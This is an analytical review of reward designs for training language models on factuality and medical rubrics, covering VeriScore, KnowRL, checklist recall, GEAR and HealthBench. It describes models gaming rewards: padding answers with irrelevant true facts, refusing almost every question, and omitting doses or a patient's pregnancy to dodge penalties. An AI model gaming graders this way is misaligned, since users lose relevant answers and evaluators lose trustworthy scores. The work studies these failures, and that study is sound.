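A model rewarded only when every claim is true gains almost nothing by stating one more fact, so the natural fix is to reward added facts as well. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* after finding that a reward for accuracy alone led to much shorter and less detailed answers. (The first author, Xilun Chen of Meta, is not the Chen behind *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*.) The evidence again concerns a close analogue of the dosage rule.

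### How the reward counts claims

The grader here is VeriScore, which looks for support for each claim in web search results. If it finds support for $S$ of the $T$ claims, the reward is

$$r = \frac{S}{1+T} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu J$$

The last term rewards relevance. $J$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The weight $\mu$ was 0.1 when the term was in use, and the researchers tried 0, 0.01 and 0.1 for the detail weight $\lambda$. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

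The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero but also makes answers with more claims score higher at equal precision. If 90% of the claims have support, the term averages 0.45 for an answer with one claim, 0.75 for five, 0.86 for 20 and 0.88 for 50. A refusal with no claims gets 0, whereas the all-or-nothing reward of Wang and colleagues gave it at least 0.8.

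The formula also shows when one more claim is worth adding. If the new claim has a probability $q$ of being supported, the term changes from $S/(1+T)$ to an average of $(S+q)/(2+T)$, which is higher whenever

$$q > \frac{S}{1+T}$$

The break-even probability for a new claim is therefore the answer's current score. An answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.857, so a claim that is 87% likely to pass is worth adding even though it is less reliable than the existing claims are on average. A detail weight of 0.1 lowers the break-even probability in this example to 0.77, while a weight of 0.01 barely changes it.

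The reward still favours cutting weak claims. The earlier example answer, with 18 claims that are each 99% likely to be true and two that are each 50% likely, scores 0.90 on average. Cutting the two doubtful claims raises the average to 0.94, but also cutting 13 of the solid ones lowers it to 0.83. Under the all-or-nothing term, that last cut increased the chance of a full reward.

### From missing facts to irrelevant ones

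Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages. In the first, the model imitated the most precise of ten sampled answers to each question. Precision rose, but supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5, as one would expect from selecting on precision alone. In the second stage, the researchers used a variant of GRPO with groups of four answers. The version they chose as their main model had 29.0 supported claims per answer, and its precision was higher too. The two stages differ in more than the scoring, but the fall in supported claims in the first and the rise in the second are consistent with the formula.

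They also trained models with different parts of the reward. The figures are averages over six benchmarks, and the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
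| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training with the precision term alone raised precision by 24.7 points and increased the number of true claims in the answers. By the measures used for the all-or-nothing reward, the answers lost no content. Yet the judge preferred the original model's answers more often than not. Adding a small bonus for detail improved both factual measures, but the judge then preferred the new answers even less often.

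The researchers found true statements in the outputs that had little to do with the question. In an early run, someone asked who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had no details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The break-even rule explains why this is rewarded. When an answer scores 0.8, any claim more than 80% likely to pass will raise the score. A small model can easily meet that threshold with general facts about immigration law, but not with guesses about one lawyer's career. The model still leaves out what the user asked for, as it would under a reward that favours brevity, but now it replaces the missing content with filler. An evaluator therefore can't detect the omission by counting true claims and would have to count relevant claims separately.

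The relevance term largely fixed this. With it, precision was still 23.1 points above the original model's, and the win rate rose to 54.4%. When the researchers raised the detail weight to 0.1, the model made 88% more supported claims than the original, but the win rate fell to 45.7%.

The relevance bonus of 0.1 decides between answers of similar precision, but it is too small to make up for the lower precision of an honest attempt at a hard question. A biography with 12 supported claims out of 20 earns 0.57, or 0.67 with the bonus, while an off-topic answer in which nearly everything is true can earn over 0.9 without it. On Factory-Hard, a set of difficult questions that humans had checked, the main model's win rate was 47.1%. All these scores come from automatic graders, since the researchers did not have humans check the answers.

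### Five methods on one benchmark

In October 2026, Amatya, Setty and colleagues tested whether such gains hold up. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reproduces five training methods, including the one from Meta, which it calls FactGRPO. Two others, FLAME and FactAlign, learn from answers that someone has ranked or labelled in advance. KnowRL and FAITH use reinforcement learning on short factual questions.

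The researchers first rebuilt each method in its original setting but could not fully reproduce the published results of any of them. They then applied all five to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting models on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA (short factual questions that models find hard), 817 from TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), about 500 requests for biographies, and about 250 other requests for factual writing.

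No method was clearly better than the untrained model. On TruthfulQA, FAITH lost about 25 points of accuracy and FactGRPO lost about 18, while the other three methods stayed within two points of the untrained model. Only two gains on long answers were significant. One was an artifact of FAITH's very short answers. The other was a rise of 0.017 in FactGRPO's combined precision and recall score on biographies, after irrelevant claims were removed.

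This is weak evidence against the Meta result. Amatya and colleagues trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published amount, and updated only a small set of added weights. The reward barely moved, from 0.704 to 0.718, so the run doesn't show what the full training would achieve. They also trained each method only once, so they couldn't measure how much results vary by chance between runs. The comparison is better evidence of how the rewards and metrics behave.

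### Irrelevant claims in a third of biographies

In the reproduction, 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained at least one supported but irrelevant claim. When asked about a humorist named Shaolin, the model wrote about the Shaolin Temple in China and scored 0.84 on the precision term. It scored 0.93 for describing what garden designers do when asked about Diego Suarez, a garden designer. Both answers come from a first run that left out the relevance term, but a second run with the full reward gave much the same results.

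The reward may not be to blame for FactGRPO's 36%, because the other methods that write at length did no better, with shares of up to 46%. An 8-billion-parameter model apparently drifts off topic whichever way it is trained. Amatya and colleagues also found that FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of irrelevant claims in a biography, but they compared biographies of different people, whereas GRPO compares answers about the same person. The formula shows an incentive to add filler, and the ablation by Chen and colleagues is better evidence that training can act on that incentive.

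The 36% is probably too high as well. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, they confirmed the automatic filter's label for 99% of the claims it had kept as relevant, but for only 55% of those it had marked as irrelevant.

Their audit also found that VeriScore rejects many claims that do have support. The annotators agreed with 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. A true fact that is hard to document therefore has a lower $q$ under the reward than its actual chance of being true, so a model trained against the checker has less reason to include it.

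### One-word answers and the score for saying nothing

In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model to act on how much it knows. They sampled six answers to each training question and sorted the question into one of four "knowledge states" by whether any answer was correct and whether the answers agreed. The reward is 1 for a correct answer plus a bonus between −2 and +2 that depends on the state.

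Like a request-triggered rule, that bonus is the same for every answer to a question, so it can't make one answer score higher than another. It therefore gives a model no incentive to refuse a question it can't answer, although one of the paper's metrics credits correct refusals. In the reproduction, the model almost never refused on FAITH's own test sets, even though 17% to 56% of the questions in each set counted as unknown.

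On the common benchmark, FAITH's biographies shrank from an average of 274 words to three during the supervised first stage, in which the model imitated the short reference answers of trivia datasets. Reinforcement learning then did not change their length, so the omission came from imitating examples and not from the reward.

The tiny answers can look like the worst or the best on the benchmark, depending on whether the evaluator counts an untriggered rule as failed, dropped or met. On the general writing requests, FAITH's average precision was 0.101, because the metric gives 0 to an answer that makes no claims. Leaving those answers out raises the average to 0.781. The two figures imply that only about 13% of the answers contained a claim, so counting the others as perfect would give about 0.97.

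### The price of a refusal

KnowRL, by Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, pays for refusals openly. The current version gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ earns on average

$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$$

by answering. This exceeds the 1 that a refusal earns only if $p > 2/3$. More generally, with rewards $c$ for a correct answer, $a$ for abstaining and $e$ for an error, answering pays when

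$$p > \frac{a-e}{c-e}$$

| Reward | Correct | Refusal | Wrong | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.67 |
| TruthRL, a related method | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.50 |
| Short questions in Wang and colleagues' 2025 training | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| KnowRL with the refusal bonus removed | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

In KnowRL, a wrong answer can earn back up to 1 point if the reasoning before it contains facts that Wikipedia supports. With full credit, a wrong answer scores 0 and the break-even accuracy falls to one half. The models are still far below that on SimpleQA, where they answer only a few percent of the questions correctly, so their best policy under this reward is to refuse nearly everything.

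In most of the reproduction runs, the model learned to refuse almost every question. When Amatya and colleagues left out KnowRL's supervised first stage, refusals rose from 7% in the first fifth of training to 97% in the last. With the first stage and the settings in the paper, refusals stayed near 0.2%. But with the higher learning rate in the released code, the model eventually refused about 98% of the time, even with the first stage.

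The supervised first stage trains the model only on correct worked answers, so the model rarely refuses afterwards. The incentive to refuse remains, but GRPO has fewer refusals to reinforce. At a refusal rate of 0.2%, only about 3% of groups of 16 would contain one. The stable run settled at an average reward of about −0.64, excluding the points for format, although refusing every question would have scored +1.

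Removing the bonus causes the opposite problem. When Ren and colleagues set the refusal reward to −1, the model refused more often at first but later guessed instead. It ended with 79% wrong answers on SimpleQA, compared with 58% when refusals earned +1. The researchers attribute the early increase in refusals to the penalty for errors. But this setting penalizes a refusal as much as an error, so the reward does not explain the increase.

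### A score that rises as correct answers fall

The first published version of KnowRL reported that accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 1.92% to 4.56%. Amatya and colleagues tested the released model on 500 of the questions and found a similar rise, from 2.00% to 5.71%. But this metric counts only the questions the model attempts. The original model got nine right out of 449 attempted, and the trained model got two right out of 35. Measured over all 500 questions, accuracy fell from 1.8% to 0.4%.

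This evaluation uses the dropping convention, which removes refused questions from the denominator, so a model can improve its score by declining questions it would probably get wrong. The score is also based on only 35 attempts, so one more or one fewer correct answer would change it by nearly 3 points.

The current version of the KnowRL paper also reports refusal and error rates. In its main test of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, training raised the refusal rate on SimpleQA from 20% to 41% and precision on attempted questions from 2.09% to 2.81%. The share of all questions answered correctly stayed at 1.7%.

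A model that is wrong nearly every time it answers ought to refuse more, and most of the answers KnowRL removes are wrong. In repeated tests of a second model, Skywork-OR1-7B, on Chinese questions, wrong answers fell from 57.9% to 28.4%, and correct answers fell from 7.1% to 3.3%. Whether that trade is good depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with a missing one, and the break-even of two thirds sets the same relative weight for every question.

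### A checklist that the answer cannot shorten

Precision is calculated only over the claims an answer makes, so the model can change the denominator by leaving claims out. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a measure of recall against a checklist fixed before training in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*. To build the checklist, the researchers, at the Chinese company Baidu, sampled eight answers to each question from the original model, extracted the claims and checked them against Wikipedia. They then removed duplicates and unimportant facts from the supported claims, leaving about 11 items per question.

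During training, a judge labels each item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. The recall reward is

$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{\text{consistent}}{\text{consistent} + \text{contradicted} + \text{missing}}$$

The denominator is always the number of items on the checklist. An answer that gets four of the 11 items right and omits the others scores 0.36, however reliable those four are.

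Rewarding recall alone would encourage guessing, because contradicting a checklist item lowers the score no more than omitting it. The full reward therefore also includes precision and truthfulness. Precision is the share of the checklist items mentioned in the answer that are correct. Truthfulness is the average rating a small model gives to all the claims in the answer, including those outside the checklist, and it is 0 if the answer makes no claims. The best weights tested were one quarter for recall, one quarter for precision and one half for truthfulness.

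Suppose an answer covers four of 11 items, all correctly, and the model could add a fifth with probability $q$ of being correct. Leaving truthfulness aside, adding it raises the reward by an average of $0.25 \times q/11$ through recall and lowers it by an average of $0.25 \times (1-q)/5$ through precision. The net effect is positive when $q$ is above about 0.69. Without the recall term, adding any uncertain item would lower the average reward. The threshold falls as the answer covers more of the list, to about 0.52 when nine items are already correct.

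Li and colleagues tested the parts separately on the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. LongWiki is a benchmark of questions based on Wikipedia articles, and its recall measure counts supported claims up to a maximum of 32. The win rate is measured against the original model on LongFact.

| Reward | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.661 | 0.435 | – |
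| Truthfulness only | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |
| Checklist only | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
| Both | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone cut recall on LongWiki by 44%, a direct measure of omission. Adding the checklist to the reward restored recall and kept about two fifths of the gain in precision. The combined reward also raised both recall and precision in the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions.

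On LongFact, rewarding truthfulness alone did not reduce the number of supported claims, but the judge still preferred the original model's answers. This resembles what Chen and colleagues found when they rewarded precision and detail, where true claims were plentiful but less useful. The benchmark's recall measure counts any supported claim, relevant or not, so it can't show whether filler caused the judge's preference.

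In another experiment, the team started from a model that had already had supervised training and rewarded precision plus the number of claims. With this simpler bonus, the model came fairly close to the checklist method, reaching LongWiki recall of 0.616 and precision of 0.568, against 0.663 and 0.597. Wang and colleagues had much less success with their bonus for the number of claims, so the effect of such a bonus depends on the rest of the reward.

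The checklist makes answers longer, as medical rubrics also do. In the 14-billion-parameter run, responses grew from about 100 tokens to about 700, with a penalty on excessive length to stop them growing further. Some of the added text contains few specific facts. In the paper's example, a biography of the lawyer Amal Clooney, the trained model corrects her date of birth but also adds vague sections on "Professional Networks and Collaborations" and "Public Advocacy and Speeches". The recall term does not discourage this, and vague statements are easy to rate as true.

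The list's quality also depends on the model that produced it. If none of the eight sampled answers contains a needed fact, the checklist has no item for it, and leaving it out doesn't lower recall. The same happens if Wikipedia doesn't support the fact, or if the filter discards it when cutting the true claims per question from an average of 38 to 11. Li and colleagues accept the first limit deliberately, since they want the model to express what it already knows. They suggest that people could add items by hand, which would matter most for facts that the original model tends to leave out.

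## Medical caveats required only when the answer gives advice

Rewards for factual accuracy resemble the dosage rule but have no separate criterion that switches on and off. Medical rubrics can contain such criteria. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a penalty for omitting a disclaimer about medical uncertainty. They think the penalty should apply mainly when the answer gives clinical advice. Whether it applies would then depend on what the policy writes, so this is a response-triggered rule and very close to the dosage rule.

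The researchers, most of them at Beihang University in Beijing, designed a reward called GEAR that turns dependent criteria on and off, and they trained several models with it. Their formula creates an incentive to withhold advice in some cases, but they did not measure how often the answers gave advice or test whether models respond to the incentive.

### How GEAR links criteria

A plain weighted sum scores each criterion separately, so an answer can lose points for omitting a disclaimer even though it gave no advice, or gain points for discussing evidence it misstated. GEAR tries to prevent this by linking the criteria in a graph. Before training, a language model reads the question and its rubric and decides which criteria depend on which others. The links stay the same for every answer to that question.

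Each link runs from a parent criterion to a child criterion and has one of three types. With a weak prerequisite, the child makes more sense if the parent is met but is still useful without it. For example, suggesting warm compresses makes more sense once the answer has identified a likely muscle strain. With a strong prerequisite, the child has little value without the parent, as when an answer rules out low potassium as the cause without explaining that the patient's level is normal. With an activation link, the parent determines whether the child applies.

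The type of link sets a retention factor $\lambda$, which is the share of the child's score that remains if the parent fails. Lv and colleagues use 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for activation links. The judge first gives every criterion a score $p_i$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the statement is true of the answer. For a penalty criterion, a high score means that the fault is present. GEAR then adjusts the scores, starting with the criteria that have no parents:

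$$\hat{q}_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{parents of } i} \left(\hat{q}_j + (1-\hat{q}_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\right)$$

A criterion without parents keeps its original score. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores, divided by the total of the positive weights:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\hat{q}_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 0.5 to the answer leaving out the warnings and 0.9 to it stating a dose. If an activation link runs from the dose to the missing warnings, the adjusted score for the missing warnings is $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$. If the probability of a dose is only 0.1, the adjusted score drops to 0.05. With a strong prerequisite instead of an activation link, it would be 0.14, and with a weak one, 0.32.

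Lv and colleagues compare GEAR with hard gating, which uses the same graph but treats each parent as either passed or failed. If the parent fails, the child does not count, whatever the type of link.

### What a link does to the value of a dose

The formula also changes what the policy gains by satisfying a parent criterion, an effect that Lv and colleagues do not discuss. Take a parent worth $v$ points, such as stating the dose, and a child with signed weight $w_c$ and score $s$. With an activation link, the child contributes $w_c s$ if the parent holds and nothing if it fails. The parent is therefore worth

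$$v + w_c\,s$$

points in total. For a link that retains a share $\lambda$, the second term shrinks to $(1-\lambda)\,w_c s$, provided the judge gives the child the same score either way.

If the child is a penalty, $w_c$ is negative and $s$ is the chance that the warnings are missing. Giving the dose then raises the expected score only if $v > (1-p)w$, the same condition as when a grader counts an untriggered rule as met. If the child is a credit for including the warnings, both terms are positive and giving the dose always raises the expected score.

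The table applies this to the earlier worked example. The dose is worth 2 points, the warnings are worth 4, and the rest of the answer earns 6 of 8. The penalty version subtracts 4 points if the warnings are missing, and the credit version adds 4 if they are included. In the GEAR columns, an activation link connects the dose to the warnings.

| Answer | Penalty, plain sum | Penalty, GEAR | Credit, plain sum | Credit, GEAR |
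|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose with warnings | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Dose without warnings | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| No dose, no warnings | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| No dose, stock warning | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.43 |

In the penalty version, GEAR raises the score of an answer with neither dose nor warnings from 0.20 to 0.60. This is fairer, since an answer without a dose has nothing to warn about. But it also makes omitting the dose the better choice for a policy that includes the warnings 40% of the time, because that policy averages 0.56 when it gives the dose. Under the plain sum, a policy could not avoid the penalty just by dropping the dose.

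In the credit version, GEAR awards the 4 points for warnings only when the answer includes both the dose and the warnings, while the dose earns its own 2 points either way. A stock warning without a dose no longer earns anything, and leaving out the dose gets the lowest score. This version has its own risk, because a dose without warnings scores higher than no dose, even for a patient who shouldn't receive one. The rubric's author therefore needs to know whether the question calls for a dose before choosing the sign.

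Penalties that share a parent add up. If three separate 4-point penalties depend on the dose and the policy incurs each of them 20% of the time, they subtract 2.4 points on average, more than the 2 points for giving the dose. The policy then scores higher on average by leaving the dose out, even though it meets each obligation 80% of the time. This could matter on HealthBench, where the average rubric has 11.48 criteria and 10.92 links, though many of those links lead to credits rather than penalties.

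Training can also make the policy state doses vaguely instead of leaving them out. If the judge assigns a 50% probability that "a standard amount" counts as a dose, the answer gets half the credit for the dose and half the penalty for the missing warnings. Vague wording therefore reduces the loss whenever the penalty for a clear dose would exceed the credit.

A stricter gate makes omission even more attractive. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), an answer that fails even one essential criterion gets no reward for its content. Suppose a rubric's author marks the dosage rule as essential and the judge counts it as met when the answer gives no dose. In the worked example, omitting the dose still earns 0.71, while giving it with a probability $p = 0.4$ of meeting the rule earns only 0.34 on average. The break-even probability rises from 0.5 to 0.83.

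### Conditions in the answer and conditions in the question

Lv and colleagues' examples include two kinds of trigger. The disclaimer penalty depends on whether the answer gives clinical advice, which the policy controls. They also suggest that a criterion for whether the user is asking for personal medical advice could activate safety penalties. That depends on the request, so a policy could not avoid these penalties by giving less advice.

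*AMARIS* (2026) contains a rubric with a rule that the user's request triggers. When the user asks a common, low-risk question about taking medicine, such as what to do after a missed dose, the answer should give practical next steps. It loses reward if it refuses without offering safe next steps or a specific reason why the case needs individual assessment. Leaving out the useful content lowers the reward because the question has already triggered the rule.

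GEAR can turn a fact about the patient into something the policy controls, because every parent in the graph is a rubric criterion that the judge checks against the answer. In the prompt that Lv and colleagues use to build the graphs, one example has an activation link from the parent "Mentions the patient is pregnant" to a penalty for recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. If an answer recommends the drug without mentioning the pregnancy, the parent fails and the penalty is not applied, even though the patient is still pregnant.

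Suppose an answer gains 2 points for mentioning the pregnancy and loses 8 for recommending an unsafe drug, but the penalty applies only if the answer mentions the pregnancy. If a policy still recommends an unsafe drug in 30% of the answers that mention the pregnancy, the penalty averages 2.4 points across those answers. That is more than the 2 points gained, so the policy scores better by leaving the pregnancy out. Simply adding up the points for each rule would apply the penalty whether or not the answer mentions the pregnancy. The example comes from a prompt, not from a trained policy, but it teaches the model that builds the graphs what an activation link looks like. Checking for the pregnancy in the user's message instead of the answer would close this loophole.

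### What happened in training

Lv and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using GRPO with groups of eight answers. Besides HealthBench, they used WritingBench, which covers long-form writing, and PLawBench, which covers legal cases. Qwen3-8B built the graphs and judged the answers during training, and the larger Qwen3-32B scored the trained models on held-out questions. The scores are averages over three training runs.

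| Reward | HealthBench, Qwen | All three benchmarks, Qwen | All three benchmarks, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | 56.7 | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 54.6 | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Conditions written into the criteria | – | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 62.9 | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gating did worse than ignoring the links between criteria. When the judge wrongly fails a parent criterion, hard gating discards every criterion that depends on it, whereas GEAR lowers their scores in proportion to the judge's uncertainty. Similarly, if a rubric author implements "only if the answer gives a dose" as a strict switch, a judge that misses a dose would also skip the caveat requirement.

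The third row comes close to a direct experiment on conditional criteria. The researchers wrote the same conditions into the text of each child criterion, producing criteria much like "If the answer gives a dose, it must include warnings", and went back to the plain sum. Averaged over both models, the score rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR, so the conditional wording achieved a little over half of GEAR's gain. However, the paper does not show the rewritten criteria or say how the judge scored a criterion when its condition was not met, so it is unclear whether the criteria encouraged models to leave content out.

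Activation links alone also can't explain the gains. The researchers told the annotating model to use activation rarely for WritingBench and PLawBench, yet GEAR improved Qwen's scores there by 5.5 and 6.8 points, about as much as the 6.2 points on HealthBench. Prerequisites probably account for most of the improvement on the first two. The graph's structure does matter. On HealthBench, a version with randomly rewired links scored 55.8, slightly below the plain sum, while a version with the right links but a single retention factor for all of them scored 60.4.

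### Did the reward count the right criteria?

GEAR also reduced "leakage", the weight that a child criterion still carries when the judge supports the child but not its parent. Leakage fell by 96.5%, from 0.0922 to 0.0032. Much of this reduction is built into the formula, which multiplies the child's score by a factor that depends on the parent's. The reduction confirms that GEAR switches criteria off as intended, but not that the policy's answers improved.

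A human check is more informative because it does not rely on the judge's scores to decide which conditions hold. On 300 human-labelled cases, leakage fell from 0.082 under the plain sum to 0.010 under GEAR. When the condition did hold, GEAR kept 65% of the child criterion's score, while hard gating kept 23%. So GEAR also weakens some criteria that should apply in full, including penalties for missing caveats.

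Two annotators also checked 180 of the links. They judged 91.7% to be valid, and the model had chosen the right type for 87.3% of those, so about one link in five was either invalid or of the wrong type. A mistaken activation link is the most serious error because it can cancel a penalty completely. The check did not cover links that the model had missed.

In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred the GEAR model's answer in 72.9% of the cases where they had a preference. They judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether the medical or legal content was correct.

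The paper reports neither a trigger rate nor the length of the answers, so these measurements do not show whether the policies avoided the caveats by giving less advice. The benchmark scores provide a little indirect evidence. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and the official HealthBench procedure, models trained with GEAR averaged 61.5, and those trained with the plain sum averaged 55.2. The official score is a plain sum without links, so a policy that stopped giving advice would lose points wherever the rubric credits that advice. A large, general loss of useful advice is therefore unlikely, but an average over a whole rubric could still hide a loss limited to the advice that triggers difficult caveats.

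The missing measurement would take little extra work, because the judge already scores every parent criterion for every answer, and a parent's average score estimates its trigger rate. One could compare these averages between models trained with GEAR and models trained with the plain sum, separately for parents that activate penalties and parents that activate credits. If the incentive affects training, advice should become rarer where it activates penalties that the policy often incurs, and more common where it activates credits. For activation parents that describe the patient, the same comparison would show whether answers had begun to leave out facts such as a pregnancy.

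### Conditional rules that physicians wrote

HealthBench already contains conditional rules in the form of penalties. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo et al., 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for use in Japan and published some of the original criteria that caused problems. In one conversation, a breastfeeding mother with postpartum depression asks whether taking her antidepressant, sertraline, at a different time would make her less groggy.

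Her rubric deducts 10 points if the answer recommends specific changes to the dosing schedule "without advising consultation with the psychiatrist first". This is the dosage rule in different words, since recommending a change triggers the obligation to advise a consultation. The same rubric gives 7 points for suggesting split or skipped doses when fatigue builds up, and deducts 8 for suggesting that schedule changes always require seeing a healthcare provider first.

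| What the answer does about the schedule | Points |
|---|---|
| Suggests split doses and advises asking the psychiatrist | +7 |
| Does not discuss changes | 0 |
| Suggests split doses and says changes always require a visit | −1 |
| Suggests split doses without advising a consultation | −3 |
| Says only that changes always require a visit | −8 |

Under the first two criteria alone, suggesting split doses raises the expected score if the policy advises a consultation more than 30% of the time, which is easy to do. The third criterion makes a gain harder. A policy that always adds a blanket instruction to see a provider averages −1 and would score higher by avoiding the subject. To gain from suggesting split doses, the policy has to recommend a consultation without presenting it as an absolute requirement, and the judge has to distinguish the two.

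Hisada and colleagues attribute the contradictions to merging several physicians' rubrics. One of their reviewers objected to the 7-point credit because patients who stop an antidepressant on their own risk withdrawal and relapse, and the Japanese version replaces that credit with a 10-point penalty. Leaving out split doses is therefore correct under the Japanese version but can be avoidance under the original. The policy behaves the same way in both cases, so an evaluator needs a medical judgment about the content before calling its omission a fault.

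Under HealthBench's grading prompt, the judge may mark a criterion as true only if every part of it holds. A penalty for "doing X without Y" therefore does not apply to an answer that never does X, such as one that recommends no schedule change. This avoids uncertainty over how to score a rule that was not triggered. But an answer can also escape the penalty by giving no advice, so the rubric needs a separate credit for useful advice.

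The word "if" in a criterion is a poor guide to whether the criterion applies only to some answers. The rubric for a question about leg cramps had a 10-point penalty for failing to advise immediate care if the cramps come with severe pain or signs of a blood clot. The "if" is part of the advice, so the criterion applied to every answer. The rubric also gave 10 points for the same advice, so omitting it made a difference of 20 points until the Japanese reviewers deleted the duplicate penalty.

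*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) counts 49,184 HealthBench criteria that are each specific to one conversation, or 85.9% of the total, and 8,053 uses of 34 shared criteria. Someone writing a criterion for one conversation can check whether the rubric also gives points for the content that triggers a penalty. A shared criterion appears in about 237 rubrics on average, so if it were conditional, the criteria that award points alongside it would differ from one rubric to the next.

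### A judge that failed an untriggered rule

Rubrics written by language models state the condition more explicitly. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and revises rubrics automatically and was tested on HealthBench questions, among others. For a question about whether the anesthetic lidocaine is available in a Nigerian village, one criterion began "If the response mentions essential medicine status" and required the answer to describe that status correctly. An answer from GPT-5.2 never mentioned the status, yet the judge failed it on that criterion in all three judgments, for an average score of 0.

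This judge marked an untriggered rule as failed, even though the rule, read literally, was met. The mistake discourages omission for the wrong reason: it rewards mentioning a medicine's official status whether or not the user needs to know it. This is only one case, and the judge sees the answer and a single criterion but not the user's question. Still, it confirms that a judge can ignore a condition even when it is written into the criterion, which may be one reason Lv and colleagues' rewritten criteria did less well than GEAR.

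A rubric can reduce the risk by also requiring the content that triggers the rule. For someone with severe throat swelling after eating peanuts, Tkachenko and colleagues' system produced a rubric with two criteria about epinephrine. One applies "If epinephrine use is discussed" and requires instructions on where to inject it. The other requires the answer to advise using an epinephrine injector if one is available. An answer that leaves out epinephrine may avoid the first criterion, but it loses credit under the second.

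The system also removes criteria that an evasive answer could satisfy. In the prompt for this step, the researchers warn that negative criteria "reward omission over engagement" and ask for a rewrite that tests what the answer should do. They exempt safety criteria that the question needs, such as a rule against recommending unsupervised use of prescription drugs. The filter may therefore keep medical penalties that an answer can avoid most easily by not mentioning the subject.

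## Medical checklists that made answers longer

A conditional penalty gives a model a reason to leave content out, but most criteria in medical rubrics are unconditional and award points for content. Policies trained on such rubrics have mostly written longer answers, sometimes four times as long as before. This is good evidence against a general tendency to omit content. It doesn't rule out that a model avoids particular items, such as a dose, because the break-even condition applies to each piece of content separately.

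### Nine tenths of the points are for adding something

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five passes over 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, over 19,806 science questions. One run in each domain used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. To see what the rubrics rewarded, the researchers had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a list, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%.

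An unconditional credit gives a policy no reason for restraint, since a failed attempt costs nothing unless another criterion catches the mistake.

The rubrics come from a dataset described in *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and built at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. The medical rubrics average more than 30 criteria each. Several models propose criteria, which are then merged using a prompt that keeps general and specific versions of the same check as separate items. A last step adds stricter checks that only the best answers pass. In one published example, a patient recovering from ankle surgery asks why the foot turns red when it touches the floor. The rubric gives 10 points for the likely cause, 10 for a list of warning signs and 5 for self-care measures, though the patient asked only about the cause.

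Li and colleagues left penalties out on purpose. When they added penalty criteria to training, the model's HealthBench score fell from 66.2 to 63.2, which they attribute to judges' poor accuracy with negative criteria. Their result is weak evidence about penalties that a model can avoid by saying nothing, because the prompt they used to write penalties mostly targets missing content, such as ignored instructions, absent cautions and shallow detail. An answer that said nothing would trigger nearly all of those penalties.

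### More complete, but less correct

In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the stronger judge, training lengthened the model's average answer from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Three frontier models then compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't.

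| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The safety row is the most relevant to the dosage rule. The model learned to add warnings, and the share of disclaimer criteria its answers met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest gain of any category, but the judges' safety rating fell slightly. This resembles the over-warning we would expect when an obligation is easy to meet, although these criteria had no trigger and required the disclaimer whatever else the answer said.

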